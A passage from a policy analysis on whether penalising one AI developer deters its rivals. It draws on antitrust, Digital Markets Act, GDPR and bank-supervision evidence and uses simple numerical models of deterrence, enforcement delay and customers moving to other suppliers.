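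Rivals' profits fell, but they should have risen if the rivals had only picked up the penalised firm's customers. The fall may mean that fear of punishment led rivals to stop fixing prices. A simpler explanation is that the penalised firm cut its prices and rivals had to match them or lose sales. Competition spreads good behaviour in this way only when buyers reward it, and buyers of AI may not reward safety.

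An investigation can also change what the investigated firms do in other markets. In *The Rise and Fall of Cartels with Multi-Market Colluders*, Zhou followed 126 firms that had fixed prices for more than one product. When the European Commission investigated a cartel, its members joined new cartels less often and left their other cartels sooner. However, the Commission eventually caught all 126 firms, and firms it never caught may have reacted differently.

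Deterrence is hard to measure in cartel studies because nobody can count the cartels that never formed or were never found. One study in the UK review found that overcharges by European cartels did not fall as the law became stricter. Deterrence may have failed, or it may have stopped the less profitable cartels and left only those that overcharged the most.

The UK government review concludes that enforcement against cartels and harmful mergers deters other firms, and that this effect can be larger than the direct one. It found little or no evidence on abuse of dominance, which is misconduct by a single powerful company. This gap matters for AI regulation because a safety case against one frontier developer would have a single large defendant whose rivals were still selling, whereas a cartel case usually names several competitors at once.

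### When a rival's gain is the purpose

In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated American telephone service and made its own equipment, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other owners. They found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation. In the 2017 version of the paper, they estimated the increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

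The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the equipment market within that industry, so a competitor with free access to its patents had few customers to sell to. The companies that gained were mostly using Bell's technology for other purposes. They benefited because the remedy gave them access to Bell's patents, which a fine would not have done.

For *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (2024), Babina, Barkai and colleagues collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department brought from 1971 to 2018. They studied those about past misconduct in local industries such as waste collection, comparing each industry in the state where the department had sued with the same industry in other states. After a suit, employment rose by 5.4 percent and business formation by 4.1 percent, and the gains lasted. Sales barely changed, which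 suggests that firms were producing more and charging less.

Babina and colleagues say their method cannot measure general deterrence. If waste companies in other states also behaved better after hearing about a lawsuit, the comparison would understate the lawsuit's effect. The study also leaves out nationally dominant companies because the researchers could find no convincing comparison group for them, and the market for frontier AI would raise the same difficulty.

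A company facing an antitrust suit may even give up customers on purpose. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, and *System Error*, a 1985 article, argues that IBM kept its mainframe prices above its competitors' during the suit because a smaller market share would help end the case. An AI developer accused of poor safety has no such motive, since losing customers does not make its model safer.

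Antitrust authorities welcome most of these results because they want new firms and cheaper products. In safety regulation, a rival's gain helps the public only if the rival is safer. The European Commission now applies both kinds of law to the same companies. In July 2026 it set binding terms for Google to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android phones (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). The measure will have worked if OpenAI wins users from Google's Gemini as a result. But if those users moved to OpenAI because the AI Office had withdrawn Gemini over a missing risk assessment, the public would be better off only if OpenAI had done its own assessment.

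Penalizing one firm can increase total harm if its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. Suppose two AI firms, Alder and Birch, have 50 customers each. Alder's customers cause an expected harm of 1 each, and Birch's cause 2 each because its safeguards are weaker, so the total is 50 + 100 = 150. If the regulator withdraws Alder's model, and 35 of its customers move to Birch while 15 stop using AI, Birch has 85 customers and the total expected harm rises to 170.

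If the withdrawal also frightens Birch into improving its safeguards, a 12 percent fall in harm per customer would be enough to cancel the increase. A fall of two-thirds, like the drop in violations at the paper mills, would cut the total to 57. Modest restraint can therefore outweigh a large movement of customers, because it applies to Birch's existing customers as well as its new ones.

The example assumes that harm grows with the number of users. For a catastrophe that needs only one malicious person and one unsafe model, the number of ordinary customers who switch firms hardly matters. Withdrawing Alder's model then achieves little if Birch's is as easy to misuse, and the benefit depends almost entirely on whether the punishment deters Birch.

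### Google Shopping and the rivals that could not wait

Enforcement against one firm does not always benefit its rivals, even when it is meant to. The European Commission opened its case on Google's shopping search in November 2010, after complaints from price-comparison sites, including Foundem, a small British company. These sites list offers from many shops and depend on search engines for visitors. They said Google displayed its own comparison service prominently and pushed theirs down the results.

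The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. It said that visits to some competing sites had suddenly dropped by 85 percent in the United Kingdom and by up to 92 percent in Germany, and that visits to Google's own service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom over the period of the abuse. Foundem had closed its comparison site the year before the decision.

Google then let competing sites bid for places in its shopping box. It cites the hundreds of sites that have taken part, but some of the original complainants object to paying Google for visitors. The EU's Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal in September 2024, almost 14 years after the case opened. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded about €465 million in damages to Idealo, a German comparison site that had survived. Idealo had asked for at least €3.3 billion.

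The fine did not fully restrain even Google. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that in July 2026 the Commission found, under a newer law, that Google was still ranking nine of its own services too favourably in search, including the shopping units covered by the 2017 decision. Google may have judged that its earlier changes were enough, or that another fine was worth risking.

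Other cases have taken nearly as long. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision. European data-protection cases have also had delays. In both Google cases, the company's products stayed on sale throughout. An AI safety enforcement case that moved this slowly would still be open after the model it concerned had been retired.

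### One deadline for every gatekeeper

The EU responded to slow cases by writing the rules beforehand. *Explaining Digital Markets Act* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Act as binding a small set of very large technology companies. The Commission calls these companies gatekeepers and designates them mainly by published thresholds. The usual test is annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, plus a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

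In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, and all six had to comply by March 2024. It later designated Booking, the travel company.

A common deadline did not produce simultaneous enforcement. The European Commission opened investigations into Alphabet, Apple and Meta in March 2024, but in April 2025 it fined only Apple and Meta. Apple's fine was €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta's was €200 million for making users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising.

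Fifteen months later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act: €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting how businesses direct customers from Google Play to other ways of buying (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had 60 days to comply before it risked further payments of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover (PPC Land, *EU fines Google 890 million euros and gives it 60 days*, 2026).

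Apple and Google run the two main stores for phone apps, and the Commission fined both for the same kind of restriction. These fines offer a rough test of whether punishing one firm restrains its rival. If Apple's fine had fully restrained Google, its closest competitor, Google would have removed its own restrictions, giving the Commission less reason to fine it.

This is an imperfect test because Google had already been under investigation for a year when the Commission fined Apple. Google did not need Apple's case to learn that the Commission was watching and that the probability of a penalty, *p*, was high. It could still learn from the case how large a fine, *F*, to expect, and that turned out to be small. Trunzik (2026) calculates in *EU-Rekordstrafen* that Google's own €890 million fine came to 0.25 percent of its revenue, although the Act allows fines of up to 10 percent.

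The companies that paid changed some of their practices. Apple rewrote its App Store terms in June 2025, while challenging the fine in court, and Meta promised in December to let EU users choose advertising based on less of their data. There is less evidence of restraint among the others. *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, finds that all six of the original gatekeepers probably still break the Act. Its evidence covers June 2025 to June 2026, after the first two fines. BEUC campaigns for stricter enforcement and collected this evidence as a complainant, so its findings are allegations. The report also cannot show how the companies would have behaved if the Commission had fined no one.

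### Did the Commission choose its targets by nationality?

Five of the seven gatekeepers are American. ByteDance is Chinese, and Booking is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent. The first three companies to pay fines were also American. When the Commission announced the first two fines, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, accused it of handicapping successful American companies while holding Chinese and European ones to different standards. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* that President Trump was threatening retaliation when the Commission fined Google.

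This complaint combines an objection to the rule with an objection to its enforcement. The thresholds do not mention nationality, and a company can use its own accounts to check whether it meets them. Europe has few platforms large enough to qualify, so a neutral test of size would produce a list dominated by American companies. Critics answer that legislators chose the thresholds knowing which companies they would cover.

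The Commission chooses the order of its cases, so it cannot use the thresholds to defend that order. BEUC includes ByteDance among the companies that probably still break the Act, so an American company could fairly ask why the Commission fined three American companies first. The Commission may have had stronger evidence against those three or seen more harm in their conduct. American courts would usually allow such a choice under *Moog*, but it can still look biased to the companies fined first.

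The AI Act could face the same complaint, since most of the leading developers outside China are American. A penalty on OpenAI would restrain Mistral, a French developer, only if Mistral expected the Commission to treat a European company the same way.

### A few developers and very few cases

Frontier developers will probably notice a rival's penalty faster than paper mills did, because there are only a handful of them, they employ people who have worked for their rivals, and the press covers their disputes closely. They also have very few cases to learn from, which makes each case more influential but its effect less stable.

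A simple learning rule shows why. Suppose Birch starts with an estimate *p*₀ of the chance that the regulator will penalise a violation, and gives it as much weight as *k* observed cases. If Birch then sees *n* violations by other developers, and the regulator penalises *m* of them, its estimate becomes (*k* × *p*₀ + *m*) / (*k* + *n*).

As in the earlier examples, let *p*₀ be 0.1 and the penalty 60, with Birch complying only if the expected penalty is above 30. *k* might be 1 under a new law, where Birch has little confidence in its first guess, and might be 10 under an old law with a long record.

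| What Birch has seen | New law: estimate and expected penalty | Old law: estimate and expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10, or 6 | 0.10, or 6 |
| One violation, penalised | 0.55, or 33 | 0.18, or 11 |
| A second violation, not penalised | 0.37, or 22 | 0.17, or 10 |

Under the new law, Birch complies after seeing one penalty, whereas under the old law it would have to see nine in a row. But under the new law, a single visible violation that goes unpunished undoes the first penalty's effect. This supports Touzet's view that the AI Office's first months will set the tone, and it means that a regulator that opens with a well-publicised case needs to be ready to bring a second.

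The paper mills responded strongly to single fines even though their law was old, perhaps because they gave recent cases extra weight. The effect faded within two years for the mills and within one in South Korea. If AI developers forget as quickly, a regulator that chooses targets will need a new case every year or so, from a group of perhaps ten companies. It would soon have penalised most of them, so selective enforcement would differ from enforcing against everyone mainly in the order in which companies were penalised.

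The mills could also see exactly what their neighbour had done wrong. A permit sets a numerical limit, monthly reports show whether a mill has exceeded it, and other mills can draw much the same lesson from a fine for doing so. The duties of AI developers are newer and less exact. Where the law holds each company to its own safety framework, as in California, Birch may decide that Alder's penalty was about the wording of Alder's promises. Birch may then promise less in its own framework, which would reduce its risk of a penalty without making its model any safer.

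A penalty also may not deter firms in other jurisdictions. Shimshack and Ward assumed that a mill responds only to its own regulator, because a fine in one state is little evidence of how strict another state is. Similarly, a penalty in California may change what developers expect from California's Attorney General but not what they expect from the AI Office. But because developers usually sell the same model in all their markets, a costly enough sanction could lead them to change that model everywhere to avoid it.

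## What delay does to a rule: evidence from European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. That day, the privacy group noyb complained about how Facebook and Instagram justified their targeted advertising. The Irish regulator fined their owner, Meta, four years and seven months later. In the United States, fining one paper mill influenced neighbouring mills for little more than a year. If the effect fades as quickly among technology companies, a regulator this slow would need many cases under way at once to keep deterring them.

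### From complaint to decision

A company with users across Europe could face 30 national privacy regulators, one for each EU country plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The GDPR's one-stop shop puts a single regulator in charge. A disputed case runs as follows:

1. A user complains to the authority at home. It passes the complaint to the lead authority, which is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment (Article 56).
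2. The lead authority investigates, hears the company and writes a draft decision.
3. The other authorities concerned receive the draft and have four weeks to object (Article 60).
4. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision (Article 65).
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in court.

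The steps after the draft have deadlines of weeks or months. For the investigation, the GDPR requires only that the lead authority send out its draft "without delay", and a case can stay at this stage for years.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases because Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, partly for tax reasons. Amazon's is in Luxembourg. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since 2018 and has concluded 79 percent of them. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so its backlog grew even though it closed 43 percent more than the year before.

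Most of those 208 complaints ended in a settlement between the user and the company. The big investigations move more slowly. At the end of 2025 the authority had 53 cross-border inquiries open. It had finished only one large inquiry that year, into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China.

Few disputes reach the board, but they tend to concern the biggest companies. By the end of 2023, the board had issued nine binding decisions on objections to a draft, eight of them on Irish drafts about Twitter, TikTok or Meta's services. Relations between Ireland and the other authorities may have improved since then. The other authorities accepted the later TikTok decision by consensus, and Ireland resolved an objection in a smaller case about Microsoft by revising its draft.

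### The complaints against Meta

A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent or a contract that makes the use necessary. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta changed its terms of service and argued that personalised advertising was part of the contract users accepted, so it did not ask for their consent. An Austrian Facebook user and a Belgian Instagram user challenged this, as SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023) recounts.

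The Irish authority sent its draft decision in the Facebook case to the other authorities in October 2021, more than three years after the complaint. The draft criticised Meta for explaining its practices poorly but accepted that a contract could, in principle, justify the advertising. Ten of the 47 authorities consulted objected, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. The other authorities also wanted higher fines than the €28 million to €36 million Ireland had proposed.

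The EDPB had two months to settle the dispute, and on 5 December 2022 it overruled Ireland. Its chair, Andrea Jelinek, said that the advertising was "not necessary for the performance of an alleged contract", quoted in IAPP's *Ireland's Meta decisions raise complex fundamental questions*. Ireland then fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, and gave it three months to comply. noyb complained in *Major EU privacy decisions against Meta’s legal basis for ads* that only €110 million of the fines was for the unlawful use of data, and the rest was for explaining that use poorly.

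Meta's revenue from customers in Europe was about $93 billion for 2019 to 2022, according to its annual reports. The fines came to less than a week of that revenue. This comparison overstates what Meta gained from the violation, because the revenue figure includes countries outside the EU and because Meta would still have earned something if it had complied, from users who consented or saw untargeted advertising. Even so, if the violation raised European revenue by only half a percent, the increase would have covered the fines.

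The fines did not end the practice either. In April 2023 Meta stopped relying on the contract and claimed a "legitimate interest" in targeting advertisements, another basis that does not require consent. Norway's authority used an emergency procedure to ban this in Norway and asked the board to extend the ban. On 27 October the board told Ireland to ban behavioural advertising on either basis throughout the European Economic Area, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EDPB issues ‘urgent binding decision’ on Meta* (2023). In November Meta began asking users to consent or pay for a subscription, and the European Commission later fined it under the Digital Markets Act for giving them that choice.

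Users had waited five and a half years for that question. A rival that asked for consent from the start would have had less data to offer advertisers during those years. How much business such companies lost as a result is unknown.

One part of the original dispute lasted even longer. In December 2022 the board had also told Ireland's regulator to investigate whether Meta was using especially sensitive data. The regulator challenged the board's power to order a new investigation and lost in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025).

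### Ireland's defence

The Irish authority can answer that it has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, and that companies fight it at every stage. MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reports that national authorities across Europe imposed €1.15 billion in 2025. The Irish authority imposed €531 million of that, nearly all of it in a single fine on TikTok.

TikTok's case shows how a company can complicate an investigation. It told the Irish data protection authority that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. The authority had to open a second inquiry. TikTok also appealed against the €530 million fine and an order to stop transferring data to China, arguing that complying with the order would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 an Irish court suspended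 the order until it could hear the appeal.

Other companies have litigated additional issues. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine from October 2024. More than a year later, the High Court spent three days hearing arguments about what kind of appeal the law allows. In December 2025, Meta sued over a preliminary draft in a dispute about a user's request for data from 2018.

Under Irish law the authority must also get a court to confirm a fine before collecting it. In 2025 it collected €125,000, all from a Dublin education board that did not oppose the court application. Ireland has collected 0.6 percent of its fines on major companies, according to noyb, quoted in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

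Luxembourg's biggest case shows why a regulator might be cautious. In March 2026 a court there annulled a €746 million fine imposed on Amazon in 2021. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

The Irish authority has sometimes got results faster without a fine. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way for users to object. In August 2024 the authority went to court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok. The following month, X agreed to stop permanently.

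But litigation and foreign objections do not explain all the delay. In October 2019 the authority opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on an Irish hospital laboratory. It finished its investigation reports in March 2021 but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. The case was purely domestic, so no other country's authority had to approve the draft.

### What a late penalty is worth

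The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. Suppose Birch skips a required evaluation and launches a model three months early, and the model adds 20 percent to its revenue. In those 90 days Birch takes in an extra 18 days' worth of its usual revenue. Whether the extra profit exceeds the fine depends on what the model costs to run.

Delay can raise the maximum fine because, as Christoph explains, the ceiling depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. If Birch's turnover grows from $20 billion to $80 billion during the case, its maximum fine rises from $600 million to $2.4 billion. A fast-growing developer could therefore pay more, relative to what it gained, than if the regulator had acted at once. But even the maximum fine would equal only eleven days' revenue, and the developer would keep the customers it had won.

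Orders lose more of their effect when they are delayed. If Birch sold its model for eight months and the case took 55 months, as Meta's did, an order to withdraw the model would come almost four years after Birch retired it.

The earlier example of a priority order can show how delay affects deterrence. A developer gains 30 by skipping safety work, the chance of detection is 0.8, and the penalty is 60. Each month the race has a 5 percent chance of ending, after which the penalty no longer deters. The table applies these assumptions to cases of different lengths.

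| Time until the penalty | Chance that the race is over | Expected penalty if the fine is 60 | Expected penalty if the fine is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% | 45.6 | 91.2 |
| 15 months | 54% | 22.2 | 44.5 |
| 27 months | 75% | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 55 months | 94% | 2.9 | 5.7 |

At the original penalty, a 15-month case is too slow to deter the developer. Doubling the penalty is enough for a 15-month case but not for a 27-month one. For a 55-month case, the penalty would have to exceed 630, more than ten times the original.

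These numbers depend on the assumption that a winner does not care about later penalties, which is too pessimistic for a company that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades. They also depend on the developer knowing how long the case will take. When a law is new, the developer may not know this, and may comply until it finds out.

### Did the GDPR itself favour large companies?

Some economists worry more about the cost of complying than about uneven enforcement. Suppose a compliance programme costs $10 million whatever a company's size. That is 0.05 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and 20 percent for one with a turnover of $50 million. The smaller company is at a disadvantage even if the regulator treats both alike.

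The GDPR offers some evidence for this view. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of that increase came from Google and Facebook gaining share.

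Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger disruption among phone apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. The store served users worldwide, so it is hard to find a comparison group unaffected by the law. Other changes at the time, such as Google's removal of apps, may explain part of the fall.

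Neither study measures the effect of fines, because regulators had hardly begun to impose them. France imposed the first large GDPR fine, €50 million on Google, in January 2019. The changes in 2018 therefore came from the rule and from companies' expectations about its enforcement.

Those expectations may have changed quickly. By the end of 2018, the total number of vendors and market concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have decided that a penalty was less likely than they had feared. They may also have worked out how to use the vendors lawfully.

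For websites and apps, fixed costs probably distorted competition more than selective enforcement, because the law imposed costs on thousands of small companies at once, while a fine affects one company. The case for this is weaker among frontier developers. California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, where a $10 million programme costs 2 percent of revenue, and the companies competing for the lead are much larger than that. When companies are similar in size, the regulator's choice of target matters more relative to fixed costs.

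Slow enforcement can also add to large firms' advantage. Small vendors lost business within a week of the GDPR taking effect, while Facebook gained market share and went more than four years without a decision on its legal basis for processing personal data. The studies cannot show how much difference a faster decision would have made.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, acted quickly against an AI developer in 2023. On 20 March a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It cited the leak, the lack of age checks and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data. At the time OpenAI had no recognised European establishment, so it had no lead authority and the Garante could act alone.

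OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Unlike the US Commerce Department in 2026, the Garante publicly set out what the company had to do to lift the ban. It did so on 11 April, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with these changes.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study what programmers lose without ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days. People still quote this figure, which measures only the chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a finished version of some software that day. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

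The economists have since replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compares more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to record any output in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

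Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, and novices had benefited most from having it. Kreitmeir and Raschky had looked at only four working days on each side of the ban, which could miss a slower effect. A longer comparison, however, gives unrelated differences between countries more time to affect the result.

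Many Italians also got around the ban. In the first working week, searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose sharply compared with other EU countries. The number of people using a hard-to-block route into the Tor anonymity network rose by about 9 percent. The studies therefore measure the effect of making ChatGPT harder to reach, not of removing it.

None of this research measured OpenAI's sales or its rivals' gains. Rivals had little to gain in April 2023, when Google had opened its chatbot, Bard, only in the United States and Britain. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy. A similar ban today could send customers to several comparable models, so the mild effects of 2023 are a poor guide to the competitive damage it might do.

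The Garante's later fine achieved much less than the ban. The authority began formal proceedings against OpenAI in January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. Other countries' regulators sent their files to Dublin, but the Garante continued its case and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the period.

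On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. According to PPC Land, the court held that a pending case must move with the company's main establishment until the regulator adopts a final decision, so the Garante had lost its authority to decide. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. At that point no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

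OpenAI had incorporated the Irish subsidiary four days after the leak and six days before the ban. The court made no finding about the company's motive. But under the ruling, a company can change its regulator partway through a case by setting up a European headquarters in another country, where the regulator may have a longer backlog of cases.

### New deadlines and a central AI office

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border investigations, the slowest part of the GDPR procedure. Regulation 2025/2518 requires authorities to finish ordinary investigations within 15 months and simpler ones within 12, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. Authorities can extend the 15-month deadline by up to 12 months in the most complex cases. The regulation also gives companies and complainants clearer rights to see and respond to preliminary findings.

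Under these limits, Ireland would have had to finish investigating the May 2018 complaints by about August 2019, or August 2020 with the full extension. The regulation applies from 2 April 2027 and covers only cases that begin after that date, as the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes, so its deadlines will not apply to the 53 cross-border inquiries open in Ireland at the end of 2025. It also does not give authorities more investigators, and an authority that rushes to meet a deadline may lose in court, as Luxembourg's did over Amazon.

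Under the AI Act, by contrast, only the Commission can enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models. Christoph argues that this avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement. A developer cannot move its case to another regulator by opening an office in Dublin, and the Commission's AI Office does not have to negotiate its draft decisions with dozens of national authorities.

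A central office would have saved at most about 15 of the 55 months the Facebook case took. Ireland sent out its draft decision after about 40 months, and the rest went on objections, the board's ruling and the final decision. The Commission took almost seven years to reach a fine in the Google Shopping case, even though national authorities could not overrule it.

The AI Office is still short of staff. The Irish authority has 295 employees for all its work, about four times as many as the AI Office had in its safety and compliance teams in August 2026. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office also depends on developers for much of its evidence, as the Irish authority did when TikTok gave it wrong information. Its power to test models itself should reduce that dependence, but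 only if it has people who can do the tests.

Centralisation also removes a safeguard. Ten other authorities objected when Ireland accepted Meta's argument about contracts, and the board overruled Ireland. Italy acted within ten days against OpenAI, which had no lead authority at the time. Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, no national authority can take over a case if the Commission is lenient with a developer because it made a legal mistake or fears American tariffs. National privacy regulators can still act on the data those models use, but they cannot use the GDPR to demand a test for dangerous capabilities.

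## Does risky activity move to firms outside the supervisor's reach? Evidence from banking

A developer cannot avoid the AI Office's supervision by opening a branch in another EU country, but its customers can switch to a developer that the AI Office struggles to supervise. If enough customers switch, a regulator could treat every Western developer alike and still fail to make AI safer.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues along these lines in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, complaining that America's allies hamper the companies that compete with China. Meta, for example, spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. ITIF argues that Chinese developers face no comparable burden at home and are expanding in the markets where American firms face the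 heaviest rules. It cites a RAND study that found Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Open-weight models make the argument stronger. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded. Developers lose control once they publish the weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The best open-weight models are Chinese, so on this view, strict action against Alder and Birch sends their users to a model that no Western regulator can test, correct or withdraw.

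ITIF takes money from large technology companies, which would gain from lighter rules. Its evidence also does not fully support its conclusion. The RAND figures show that users can move quickly, but those users moved towards a cheap new model seven months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The largest gains were in developing countries, where EU law does not apply. A Chinese developer that sells its model in the EU has the same duties as an American one, although the Commission may find it hard to inspect a company with no staff or property in Europe, or to collect a fine from it.

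Enforcement can still be worthwhile if some customers leave. Suppose each customer causes an expected harm of 1, and enforcement cuts this to 0.6 for those who stay with supervised developers. Those who move to an unsupervised developer cause 2 each. If a share *m* moves, average harm is 0.6(1 − *m*) + 2*m*, which is below 1 if *m* is less than about 29 percent. If the unsupervised developer's customers cause 4 each, the limit drops to about 12 percent. If they cause only 1 each, enforcement reduces harm unless everyone leaves. Whether enforcement reduces harm therefore depends on how many customers move and how much worse their new supplier is. Economists have studied both in banking.

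### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks have long had several possible supervisors. Economists can't tell whether some are more lenient just by comparing the banks under each, because banks help choose their supervisors. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a 1994 law that let state and federal examiners take turns at banks with state charters (licences to operate), switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on how a bank was doing, so they could compare the same bank under state and federal examiners.

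Every examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 that covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. Federal and state examiners applied the same rules, but between 1996 and 2010 federal examiners issued 62 percent of the downgrades and 69 percent of those to a 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

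Banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits when federal examiners supervised them. Some of these changes began in the six months before the federal team arrived. But the banks' lending did not grow more slowly, so stricter supervision did not drive business away, at least over a year or so.

Lenient supervision may have done harm. Banks whose federal and state ratings differed by one standard deviation more than average were 40 percent more likely to get into serious trouble later. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. These are correlations. In 2013 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but in the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

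State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, probably because they worried about local jobs and lending. States that spent less on training were also more lenient. There was no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. Worry about local jobs could also lead states with frontier AI laws to enforce them differently, since California has far more AI jobs to lose than Illinois.

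The study also hints that some banks sought lenient supervision, since their choices of which state to enter or relocate to were related to how lenient that state's examiners were. But few banks in the sample relocated or changed charters, so most stayed under the stricter examiner when its turn came.

### Countrywide picks a new supervisor

Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, left its two federal supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, give two reasons. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked a type of mortgage that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

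In March 2007, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) approved a new charter that made Countrywide a thrift, a savings bank that specialises in mortgages (Inside Mortgage Finance, *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete*, 2007). The press expected easier supervision and lower capital requirements, as HousingWire reported at the time. An OTS official later said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect gentler treatment.

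The OTS had a reason to be welcoming, because it would lose money if it annoyed a large firm into leaving. It was funded by fees from the firms it supervised and competed with other agencies for the largest ones, according to UPI (2008). One of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 percent of its budget, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

Countrywide was close to collapse within a year of switching charters, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. The new charter can't have been the main cause, because Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before the switch. But Countrywide had looked for a friendlier supervisor while under pressure, and found one within months. In 2010 Congress decided to abolish the OTS, and the OCC had to absorb its work by July 2011, as HousingWire noted.

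OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had a similar effect in European privacy law, whatever the company intended, because it took the Italian case away from the Italian regulator. The AI Act largely prevents this for general-purpose models, though a developer could still withhold a model from Europe and lose the European market.

### When borrowers went to other lenders

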